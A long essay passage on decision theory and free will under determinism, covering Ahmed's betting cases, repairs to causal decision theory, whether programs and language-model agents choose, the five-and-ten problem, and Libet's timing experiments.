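In Ahmed's case, Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, *P*, written on it. He offers Suzie a choice of two bets that *P* is true. With Bet 1 she stakes $1 to win $10, and with Bet 2 she stakes $10 to win $1. Before she chooses, he tells her what *P* is: the past state of the world determined that she would take Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true.

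| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column. Ahmed makes *P* about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, which Suzie can't influence. She can't influence the laws of nature either. So a causal decision theorist gives *P* the same probability, *p*, for both bets:

- Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.
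- Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10.

If *p* is a half, for example, Bet 1 is worth $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth −$4.50. Whatever *p* is, causal decision theory recommends Bet 1.

But only two of the four results in the table can happen. If Suzie takes Bet 1, the past determined that she would, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1. Evidential decision theory assigns the bets these values. Causal decision theory recommends a certain loss over a certain gain, and Ahmed concludes that the theory is false.

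The $10 prize enters the calculation because causal decision theorists usually interpret "if she took Bet 1" using David Lewis's account of such conditionals. Suppose Suzie in fact takes Bet 2 by lowering her hand. To find out what would have happened if she had raised it, we imagine a world with exactly the same past until shortly before she acts, when a "small miracle" occurs. Perhaps a neuron fires when the actual laws would have prevented it, and her hand goes up. Nothing about Christmas Day, 10 million BC, has changed, so *P* is still true and she collects $10.

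For most choices, the miracle doesn't affect an option's value. Ahmed imagines Richard Nixon wondering whether to press a button on his washing machine. If Nixon wants to know whether his shirts would be clean by teatime, it makes no difference whether pressing the button would have required a tiny violation of the laws of physics. But Suzie's prizes depend on what the past and the laws determine, so the violation is worth $10 to her.

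*P* also concerns the *actual* laws, even when we evaluate it in an imagined world that breaks them, so the miracle itself doesn't make *P* false. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains the underlying difficulty. People can't influence the distant past or the laws, so it seems right to hold each fixed when comparing options. But in a deterministic world the past and the laws together imply what a person will do, so we can't hold both fixed and vary the choice.

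Given determinism, nobody can ever win $10 with Bet 1, whereas a two-boxer sometimes leaves with $1,001,000 because the predictor has made a mistake. So a causal decision theorist who says that Suzie should take Bet 1 and accept the loss can't rely on the comparison with two-boxers, who accept that they will probably find the opaque box empty. Appealing to a better-informed self also fails, because if Suzie knew that *P* was true, she would know that she was going to take Bet 2 and couldn't sensibly plan to win $10 with Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, call this kind of betting wishful, which seems right.

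### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

Another defence of causal decision theory is that it gives Suzie no bad advice because she isn't facing a decision. Howard Sobel argued similarly that an agent facing a predictor who can't be wrong can't consistently think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson point out that if this reasoning works for Suzie, it works for anyone who believes in determinism, whatever they are deciding about. This is van Inwagen's charge of inconsistency again, and compatibilists can give the same replies.

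James Joyce's defence is more careful. He thinks that whether someone faces a genuine choice depends on how she has to describe it. If Mara is deciding whether to take an umbrella, she only needs to consider whether it will rain. She can leave out what the laws of nature determine about her taking it, so she can treat the choice as hers even if determinism is true. Suzie can't leave this out, because her prizes depend on it. In Joyce's view, an agent whose possible circumstances each imply one particular act is trying to find out what she will do rather than deciding what to do.

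It's hard to see why the prizes should make this difference. Suzie doesn't know which bet the past determines she will take, and she can still compare the bets and act on the comparison. If she counts as deciding when she picks a hat in the morning, Billy's offer of a dollar for predicting her own behaviour doesn't obviously stop her from deciding here. Kment adds that the past might determine that Suzie takes Bet 2 *by* determining that she genuinely decides to take it.

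People in Suzie's position can also need advice. In a case from Sandgren and Williamson, two people each have to choose between bets *A* and *B*, and three hypotheses about the past are possible:

| | *P* (determines *B*) | *Q* (determines *A*) | *R* (determines *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| *B* | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of *Q*, and Ian is practically certain of *R*. If Barbara takes *A*, she can expect to lose 100, so she should take *B*. If Ian takes *A*, he can expect to win 200, so he should take it. Telling them both that they have no decision to make, and can do as they like, would ignore this obvious difference.

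The defence has a stranger consequence in Kment's bet on determinism. A person is almost certain that determinism is true. She can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she has a genuine choice only if determinism is false, so she should consider only that possibility and bet against determinism to win $1.

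### Elga's two bets and Fusco's reply

Ahmed's argument does not rule out a better version of causal decision theory that gets his cases right. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a very large family can do everything that causal decision theorists want. On these theories, an option's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them on the supposition that she takes the option. Evidential decision theory and the main versions of causal decision theory belong to this family and differ only in how they carry out the supposition.

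In both of Elga's cases, the agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. She thinks that *D*, a deterministic theory of physics, is probably true. In Betting on the Laws, she endorses *D* by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about speaking the truth, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

In Newcomb on the Past, she cares instead about *H*, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with *D*, implies that she raises her hand now. She badly wants *H* to be true, and she would slightly rather keep her hand down. Because she can't influence the state of the world in 1900, a causal decision theorist should tell her to keep her hand down, just as he tells the player in Newcomb's problem to take the extra $1,000.

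The letters in the table stand for her probabilities on each supposition. The zeros mark combinations that can't happen, because if *D* is true, she raises her hand if and only if *H* is true.

| | *H* and *D* | *H* without *D* | *D* without *H* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

In Betting on the Laws, she should raise her hand only if she is more likely to speak the truth by endorsing *D* than by denying it. *a* is the probability that she endorses *D* truly, and *d* + *f* is the probability that she denies it truly. So *a* must be greater than *d* + *f*, and therefore greater than *d*.

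In Newcomb on the Past, she should keep her hand down however much she wants *H* and however slightly she dislikes raising her hand. This holds only if *H* is no more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down. So neither *a* + *b* nor *a* can be greater than *d*. But Betting on the Laws requires *a* to be greater than *d*, so no theory in the family can give both answers.

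Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that *a* and *d* must be the same in both cases. The prizes can change how likely a person thinks she is to take each option, which can change her other probabilities. In one of Fusco's examples, someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A superb predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected him to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to go. If he is 75% sure that he'll stay, he should be about 75% sure that the money is in Hoboken, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But as he rides towards Secaucus, he becomes more confident that the $15 is there, and by the time he arrives he is sure that he chose well.

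Elga's agent could change in a similar way. As she makes up her mind to raise her hand in Betting on the Laws, or to keep it down in Newcomb on the Past, she becomes more confident that *D* implied she would do so. She may begin both problems with the same probabilities, but she acts on different ones. If she faced both problems at once, she would have to add the prizes together. Keeping her hand down would then be better in every possible circumstance only if she disliked raising it more than she valued speaking the truth. Otherwise she would face a trade-off, and causal decision theory doesn't determine in advance which option is better.

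This is a good reply to the proof, but it relies on option credences, which Levi thought had no use in deliberation. It also requires the agent to be able to raise her confidence in either option at will. Fusco accepts this, and suspects that an agent who couldn't do it wouldn't be facing a decision. Fernandes would object that people can't just choose what to believe about their own actions, although someone on a bus to Secaucus has evidence about where he is going.

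The reply helps Suzie less. As long as *P* has the same probability whichever bet she is considering, Bet 1 stays $9 ahead however her expectations change as she deliberates.

### Repairing the calculation

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep causal decision theory for ordinary choices and change it only where determinism causes trouble. In their first example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. If it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if not, she loses $10. The standard causal calculation values the bet at almost $9,900. But Simone also knows that if the proposition is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. So if she does bet, she can only lose $10.

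Their solution has three steps. The agent strikes out any combination of an option and a circumstance that she knows would break the laws of nature. For each option, she rescales the probabilities of the remaining circumstances so that they add up to 1. Then she calculates expected utility as before. Suppose Suzie thinks that *P* is 60% likely:

| | *P* is true (60%) | *P* is false (40%) | Value after rescaling |
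|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Impossible | −$1 | (0.4 ÷ 0.4) × −$1 = −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | Impossible | (0.6 ÷ 0.6) × $1 = $1 |

She should take Bet 2, and she would get the same values if she thought *P* was 5% or 95% likely. (In Sandgren and Williamson's own version of the case, Bet 2 pays $2, so it comes out at $2.)

Evidential decision theory gives the same figures for Suzie, but for a different reason. Sandgren and Williamson strike out the $10 prize because trying to win it is futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news. In an ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the player doesn't know of any combination that would break the laws, so she strikes out nothing and takes both boxes. Mara doesn't strike out anything either. If she is a determinist, she believes taking one of the jobs would break the laws, but she doesn't know which one.

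The method is less clear when the agent isn't certain. Sandgren and Williamson don't commit to an answer for the case where Suzie is only 99% confident that winning $10 would break the laws. If only certainty counts, she strikes out nothing and should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, there has to be a cut-off, and it would be odd if her choice depended on whether she was 99% or 98.99% confident.

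Kment's repair starts from the more general principle that people should hold fixed whatever their decision doesn't affect. An agent should therefore evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts she holds fixed, including the past and the laws. When Suzie considers Bet 1, she assumes that the past and the laws allow her to take it. Since she is certain of determinism, she concludes that they determined she would take it, so *P* is false and she would lose $1. By the same reasoning, she would win $1 by taking Bet 2.

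The two repairs give different answers when Suzie's bets also depend on a coin toss. In Kment's example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising her hand wins Suzie $1 if *either* the past determined that she would lower it *or* the coin landed heads. Lowering her hand wins her $1 if the past determined that she would lower it *and* the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so if she raises her hand, she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she lowers it, she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

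On Kment's theory, she should lower her hand. But each option can lead to winning or losing without breaking any law, so according to Kment, Sandgren and Williamson have nothing to rule out, and they agree with standard causal decision theory that she should raise it. They could avoid this result by listing the coin and the past as separate circumstances, but the circumstances in their theory specify only which prize each option would bring.

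However, Kment's theory has the surprising result that, in Newcomb's problem, a convinced determinist should take one box and someone convinced that her choice is undetermined should take both. If the player is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, she should use the evidential calculation, on which one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that they don't, she should use the causal calculation. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, if she thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is unsure whether her choice is determined, the value of each option is a weighted average of its values on the two assumptions.

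This change is also very abrupt. Suppose the player comes to think that the past makes her choice 99% likely, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. As long as she thinks the past doesn't determine her choice, she should still take both boxes. Once she thinks it does, the value of one-boxing jumps by $490,000. Kment replies that her probabilities jump too. If her choice is undetermined, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the past gives her no information about the opaque box. If her choice is determined, the same assumption implies that she one-boxes, so the million is 99% likely to be in the box. This explains the jump, but it still seems strange that a choice about money should depend on whether physics leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance that she will choose otherwise.

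Other philosophers have tried to keep the calculation but change the conditionals. Cian Dorr argues that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different all along. On that view, if Suzie raised her hand, *P* would be false. The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* observes that a causal decision theory stated with such conditionals gives Ahmed's preferred answers. But Kment shows that the problem returns if Billy simply rewrites *P* to concern what the laws imply when combined with the *actual* state of the world yesterday. If Suzie acted differently, neither the laws nor that description would change, so *P* would keep its truth value and Bet 1 would again look $9 better.

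Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if someone had chosen differently. He thinks both claims seem true when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, and that theories such as causal decision theory face problems if they reject either one.

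Calum McNamara makes the conditionals depend on context. This is plausible for ordinary speech, where people hold different facts fixed for different purposes. When the player in Newcomb's problem asks what would happen if she took both boxes, it's natural to hold the contents of the opaque box fixed. When Suzie asks what would happen if she took Bet 1, it's at least as natural to hold fixed that *P* is true only if she takes Bet 2, in which case she would lose $1. But this kind of theory needs a rule for which facts are relevant to a given decision. Without one, a theorist could choose the context that gives the answer he wanted.

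### Whether the options have to be open

Although Suzie is certain that only one of her bets is metaphysically open, evidential decision theory, Sandgren and Williamson's theory and Kment's theory all give each bet a definite value, and they agree on the values. So a theory of rational choice can compare options without assuming that more than one is metaphysically open, or that the agent believes so. But the agent must be able to suppose consistently that she takes each option. Suzie can do this because she doesn't know which bet the past determined she would take. She can suppose that the past led her to take Bet 1, or that a different past led her to take Bet 2.

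Ahmed thinks people should therefore picture a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, rather than as a fork in one road. On this picture, Kapitan's hiker has been on one of two paths since long before he was born, and he finds out which by choosing. For most decisions, the pasts would differ only in microscopic ways that nobody cares about, so he can keep picturing a fork.

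Joyce could accept all the figures and still say that Suzie is discovering, rather than deciding, what she will do. A formula can rank two bets for someone who is asleep, so the values of Suzie's options don't prove that she is deciding. But they do remove one reason for thinking that she can't be, which was that determinism would leave her with nothing sensible to compare.

This works only because Suzie doesn't know that *P* is true. If she somehow learned it, there would be no circumstance left in which Bet 1 is worth taking seriously, and Sandgren and Williamson's theory would not permit her to take it. Kment's theory would require her to assume something she is certain is false, and on the usual formula for conditional probability the value of Bet 1 would be undefined. So these theories require something close to Pereboom's epistemic openness. People easily meet this requirement, since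 nobody can work out from the state of the world in 10 million BC which hand she is about to raise. A computer program that can prove things about its own code may not meet it, and reasoning about an option it never takes can lead it into what decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem.

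## Agents whose behaviour is fixed by a program or by training

People often deny that computers can decide anything, on the grounds that a computer only does what its program makes it do. Given the same input, a simple program always produces the same output. But if determinism is true, Mara would also take the same job every time, given exactly the same past and laws, so this reason would count against her too. Programs make good test cases because anyone who can read the code can see how they produce their output.

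### A stored table and a searching program

Suppose an ambulance station uses a program to choose between two routes, one over a bridge and one through a tunnel. Every trip has to take less than 30 minutes. Without traffic, the bridge route takes 12 minutes and the tunnel route takes 15. Sensors report a delay of 0, 5 or 10 minutes on each route, so there are nine possible inputs.

The search program lists both routes, works out how many minutes each would leave to spare, and returns the one that leaves more. If the bridge has a 5-minute delay and the tunnel has none, the bridge leaves 30 − 12 − 5 = 13 minutes and the tunnel leaves 30 − 15 = 15, so the program returns the tunnel.

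The table program does no arithmetic. It has a stored answer for each input:

| | No tunnel delay | 5-minute tunnel delay | 10-minute tunnel delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge delay | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| 5-minute bridge delay | Tunnel | Bridge | Bridge |
| 10-minute bridge delay | Tunnel | Tunnel | Bridge |

The two programs always give the same answer, and each can give only one answer to any input. But before the sensors report anything, the table already contains the answer "tunnel", while the search program contains only a fixed rule for choosing, which implies that answer. Somebody had to compare the routes to fill in the table, perhaps by running the search program nine times, so the table stores choices already made.

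The difference between the search program and the table matters if roadworks add 5 minutes to the bridge route. If an engineer changes the bridge time in the search program from 12 to 17, the program's answers change in the three cases where both routes have equal delays. To correct the table, she would have to compare the routes again to find those three entries.

Both programs compute the same function from delays to routes, but they differ in what happens inside the machine, not only in how we describe them. While the search program runs, it stores the number of minutes that the tunnel would leave to spare, and the table program stores no such number. If the engineer changed that number from 15 to 12 in the example above, the search program would return the bridge.

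The line between them isn't always sharp. A program could calculate each answer once, store it, and look it up the next time. It would then be a little like Mara at eleven, who has her answer and is no longer working it out. But Mara would reopen the question if the school raised its offer, while the program would keep returning the old answer until someone deleted it.

### Choice machines

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, thinks that people are machines that make choices, and that they can do so even in a deterministic universe. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he imagines a virtual world in which the program and the starting conditions fix everything that happens. An agent in this world works out that it would get some fruit if it moved right and would fall off a cliff if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

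Drescher defines choice as a computation in which an agent selects an action according to how desirable things would be if it took that action. He thinks the agent still chooses when its action is determined in advance, just as a computer still adds up a list of numbers when the total is determined in advance. The computation also makes a difference, because an agent that carries it out will get more of what it wants than one that acts at random or does nothing because it believes the future can't be changed.

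By this definition, the search program chooses a route and the table program doesn't. The comparison with addition has a weakness, because some philosophers, including Steward, think choosing requires something like the ability to do otherwise, while no one thinks adding requires that the total could have been different. Drescher has shown that weighing options is possible and can be useful in a deterministic world. If Steward says that such weighing isn't choosing, she has to add an undetermined power to refrain, which isn't needed to explain how the agent gets the fruit.

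The search program does fall short of deciding in the sense that applies to Mara, but for another reason. It returns "tunnel" and stops, so it has no intention that guides what it does next. A better program might reserve a lane in the tunnel, plan the rest of the trip around it, and compare the routes again only if it received news of a long delay. That would be more like having made up one's mind, and the program could do all of it with only one possible output.

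Drescher also thinks that people sometimes have a choice about things they can't cause. He defines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if its state then leads, by the laws of physics, to his raising his hand now. If he wants the universe to have had that property, he only has to raise his hand. Suzie's situation is similar, and by the same reasoning she should take Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, Drescher would take only the box that may hold the million, even in a version where he can see the million inside. He admits that this is shockingly counterintuitive, and that a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be the case if" means, which he doesn't give in his talk.

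### What "could" means in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about artificial intelligence, proposes an explanation of why people feel that they could do several things even if the laws of physics allow only one. He starts with one of the simplest planning programs, which receives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The program builds up a collection of states it has found a way to reach and labels them "reachable from START". Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can label Berkeley as reachable without getting into the car.

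He thinks people's brains do something similar, and that labelling an outcome this way feels like being able to reach it. Actions have to start out with the label, because otherwise the search would have nothing to build on. For example, if someone can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then she can break the window.

A search labels a state "reachable" when it has found a path to it, and it rules some other states out. An action can therefore be labelled reachable even though the agent will certainly not take it. In this sense, someone could jump off a cliff if she wanted to, even if it's physically impossible that she will ever want to. Yudkowsky suggests that when people hear that determinism is true, they take it to mean that every action except one has already been ruled out in the search, which seems to contradict their sense that they could take any of them.

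This is the conditional sense of "can" again, so Lehrer's case of the red sugar balls counts against it as an account of ability. A label can also be wrong, as when Mara treats the school job as reachable after the school has filled the post. So Yudkowsky's account explains why a deliberator regards several options as open, but it doesn't show that she has leeway.

He gives a good reason why a decision procedure has to treat several options as open. It can't compare actions without working out what would follow from each, and it can't identify the winning action until it has finished comparing them. He says that nobody can write a decision algorithm that just outputs the only action it can possibly output. The table program is only an apparent counterexample, since somebody had to compare the routes beforehand for it to work.

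One reader of the post objected that deliberating might be like a child's experience of "playing" a video game that is running on its own. Another answered that the child's actions don't affect the game, whereas what happens in a person's brain causes what her body does. The same answer applies to the search program, since changing its estimate of the tunnel changes its output.

### The five-and-ten problem

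The search program can easily compute what would happen if it returned "bridge", because it has no information about its own code and treats its output as a variable to be set. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what can go wrong when a program can reason about itself as part of the world.

In their example, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Both the agent and its world are programs, and the world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

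This happens partly because, in standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, the statements "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true. Logicians call such statements vacuously true.

Let *Z* be the statement that if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0. The argument then goes as follows:

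1. Suppose that there is a proof of *Z*.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of *Z* is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. So if there is a proof of *Z*, then *Z* is true. The agent can prove this from its own code and the world's.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if one can prove "if there is a proof of *Z*, then *Z* is true", one can also prove *Z*.
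6. So there is a proof of *Z*. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it concludes that taking it would bring nothing, and it concludes this only because it doesn't take the $10. This resembles the reasoning that Joyce called fallacious, but the agent makes no logical mistake. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and because the agent never takes the $10, it never gets the evidence that would correct it.

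The result depends on the agent taking the $5 when it finds a proof of this kind. A different agent might look for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action the proof shows to be better. It would take the $10 here, because it is very easy to prove that each choice pays its face value. But if the world were harder to predict, the spurious proof could be shorter than the genuine one.

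An agent's uncertainty about itself doesn't reliably solve this problem. People often suggest that real agents would always have some, if only because hardware can fail, but an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can run into the same problem within the 95%. Uncertainty can also produce bad reasoning. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly, because it assumes its reasoning would be impaired at the time. If that is why it always goes left, its choice isn't based on anything it has learned about the right-hand path.

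Another remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. For example, it can follow a rule to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which one it will take. Over many similar choices, it can then learn what each action leads to. But an action taken unexpectedly can have different results from the same action taken as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft, being unable to predict it or dismissing it as a one-off, but wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing. An agent that learned from its random thefts would wrongly conclude that it could adopt such a policy and still get the job.

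Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs conditionals about what would follow from something logically impossible, such as a program returning an output that its code rules out. They discuss two attempts to provide such conditionals, one using graphical models and one using proof search. Many existing accounts of "if" can't be used here because they don't cover impossible suppositions.

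The five-and-ten problem arises when an agent can draw conclusions about what it will do before it has compared its options. Determinism alone doesn't cause it, since the search program is deterministic and doesn't have the problem. Pereboom's condition of epistemic openness excludes agents who are certain what they will do, and the rule about taking a different action enforces something like that condition. The cosmic ray example shows that an uncertain agent also needs a sensible estimate of what the other option would bring. People seem able to make such an estimate even when they know what they will do. Someone who is sure she'll take the $10 may think she would take the $5 only if she were blind, but she still knows that $5 is less.

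### Alternatives at the level of agents

The philosopher Christian List accepts that free will requires alternatives, but he thinks we should look for them at the level at which we describe agents, not at the level of physics. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) sets three conditions for a system to have free will. It must be an intentional agent, which acts on states like beliefs and desires; it must have alternative possibilities; and its beliefs, desires and similar states must make the difference to what it does.

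*Only what exists can cause* (2022), which defends a rival view, summarises List's argument for alternatives using the example of someone wondering which charity to give to. Many different arrangements of particles would count as the same state of mind, and some may lead to a gift to one charity and some to another. So more than one choice is possible given the person's state of mind, even though only one is possible given the exact arrangement of particles. List holds that free will depends on the possibilities relative to the state of mind.

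He argues that explaining anyone's behaviour by their goals assumes such alternatives. Political scientists explain a vote by supposing that the voter could choose between parties, compared them and picked one on that basis. If engineers can explain an AI system's behaviour well only in this way, he thinks they have the same reason to believe that the system has alternatives.

That doesn't give free will to every program that searches. List discusses a chess computer that scores each legal move and plays the best. We could instead describe it as a rule that maps each position to the next, without mentioning choices. Since that description works equally well and is arguably simpler, he says we shouldn't attribute free will to the computer. The nine-entry table would be an even simpler replacement for the search program. But nobody could write out a table for chess, and List notes that if stating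 the rule requires the scores, the description may still involve choice.

His three conditions separate the table program from the search program to some extent. The search program's estimates affect its output, which is part of what he means by control. But its alternatives are harder to find. If we know its goal and the delays it has received, we can tell which route it will return without knowing anything about its circuits, so it still has only one possible output at the level of goals and information.

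Critics doubt that the argument works even for people. Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will* (2019) accepts List's claim that the laws of psychology are as real as the laws of physics, but denies that the indeterminism of psychological laws must be equally real. That indeterminism may only reflect how much the psychological description leaves out. In the interview *Free Will Is Real*, List told Horgan that nothing so far supports a deterministic picture of psychology. That reply seems to miss the objection, which is that physics might determine a choice even if psychology doesn't.

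List has said that someone could refute him by showing that determinism in physics rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. Gebharter (2019) claims to show this in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, using a simple probabilistic model and only assumptions to which List is committed. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's model is consistent but don't think it amounts to a satisfactory compatibilism. Kokko argues in *How to Amend Christian List’s Theory on Free Will* that the theory as it stands doesn't address the problem of luck. If nothing at the level of agents determines which option a person takes, the choice may seem to be a matter of luck.

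List thinks a system can qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without goals is "practically infeasible". But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. Laplace's imaginary intelligence could predict Mara from the positions of her particles, and she wouldn't stop deciding because it existed. List can answer that a good explanation is only evidence of a capacity and doesn't create it. We would then still need to know what the capacity is, and looking at how a system compares its options seems a better way to find out than asking how hard it is to describe the system differently.

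### Agents built from language models

Nobody writes out a language model's rule for choosing. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples or earn high scores, and these numbers normally stay the same while people use the model. Someone might say that training has therefore already decided everything the model will do, and Cohen raised a similar worry about Betty, whose community's training ensured which button she would press. But training could leave a model with something like the table, something like the search program, or a mixture, and only examining its internal workings could show which.

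Some researchers describe language models as "stochastic parrots" that merely produce statistically likely text. List replies by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, and that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside models that reliably encode places and dates. This is some evidence that the models have a map of the world, but not yet that they use it to compare actions.

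Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further than List and argues that some existing systems already have what he calls functional free will. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. They set their own goals, break them into steps and adjust their tactics to what happens. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* identifies his two cases as Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone.

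In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says the test is whether an observer must assume that a system makes free choices to understand its behaviour. List objects to the word "functional", which he thinks may suggest a lesser kind of free will. A bigger problem is that an observer who sees only a system's outputs may find it useful to talk of choices whether or not the system compares any options. She couldn't tell the search program from the table. The drone adds little evidence, since its inventor could stipulate that it meets the conditions. Voyager is a better case because someone can check whether changing one of its plans changes what it does.

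List thinks a system could choose between options without experiencing anything. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that free will should be distinguished from merely functional autonomy, and connects it with conscious experience. It cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. These studies are about what people mean by "free will", so they don't settle whether an unconscious system could decide. But if being torn between two jobs is partly a feeling, a system without feelings could do at most part of what Mara does.

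### Choosing an output at random

Language models also seem to differ from the search program in that they can give different answers to the same question. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose someone describes Mara's two offers to a model and asks for a one-word answer, and the model gives "hospital" a probability of 70% and "school" 30%. If the procedure picks the most probable token, the answer will always be "hospital". If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about three answers in ten will be "school".

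Users can often adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. At a temperature *T*, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "hospital" rises from 70% to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5, and falls to about 60% at a temperature of 2.

So several outputs are possible given the model and the question. They needn't be metaphysically open, because computers usually make the random draw between them with a formula that gives the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value. If the draw depended on an undetermined physical event, more than one answer would be metaphysically open, but that event would be no more sensitive to salaries or night shifts than the formula is.

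List quotes Floridi and Sanders, who describe some artificial agents as "already free in the sense of being non-deterministic systems". By that standard alone, an undetermined die would be free. If every row of the table program stored a 70% chance of the bridge and a 30% chance of the tunnel, the program would have two possible outputs for each input but still wouldn't compare the routes. The search program does compare them, even though it has only one possible output for each input. Yudkowsky similarly says that a person who decided at random could hardly be said to be in control.

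Mara could toss a coin to choose a job, but she wouldn't have decided unless she accepted the result and began to plan around it. A model draws a token without any such acceptance, but the draw affects what follows because the model calculates each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn. If it draws "hospital", it may go on to give reasons for taking the hospital job.

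If the model writes its reasons before it names a job, chance can affect the reasons too. An early random draw might produce a sentence about night shifts, and by the time the model reaches its answer, "school" might have a probability of 95%. The draw has affected which considerations came up, much as Mara might happen to remember the night shifts at half past nine. Whether those reasons made any difference depends on whether the model's answer was still unsettled when it wrote them, which researchers can try to measure.

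## Experiments on when people and animals become committed

Neuroscientists have been trying to time people's decisions since at least the early 1980s. They look for a change in the brain before a person moves and ask whether she had already decided by then. Psychologists look for signs of what people will choose while they still say they are undecided. Either sign might mean that the person is no longer uncertain, or only that one outcome has become more likely.

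### Libet's clock

The readiness potential is a slow change in voltage at the scalp that can begin a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, compared its start with the moment when people first feel they want to move. They got usable recordings from five college students, each of whom watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, the student flicked her right wrist or fingers whenever she felt like it. They had told her to let the urge come by itself, without planning. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

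The researchers averaged the brain recordings over series of 40 movements. In some other series, students reported when they had actually moved.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential starts, in series where students recalled some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential starts, in most series where every movement felt spontaneous | 535 ms |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms |
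| Student reports actually moving | 86 ms |

The last figure shows that the reports were slightly inaccurate, since a movement can't begin before the muscles act. Students also reported faint pulses on the hand about 47 ms before the pulses arrived. Correcting for this 47 ms error puts the feeling of wanting to move about 150 ms before the movement, which widens the gap between the start of the brain activity and the feeling. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

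It's less clear that the students were deciding anything at that point. Before the recording started, they had agreed to flick their wrists, so only the timing was left open, and they had been trying not to plan that. The researchers offered them the words "urge", "intention" and "decision" for what they were timing, and they mostly chose "wanting" or "urge". They also occasionally had urges they didn't act on, so the time they reported wasn't necessarily the time they became committed.

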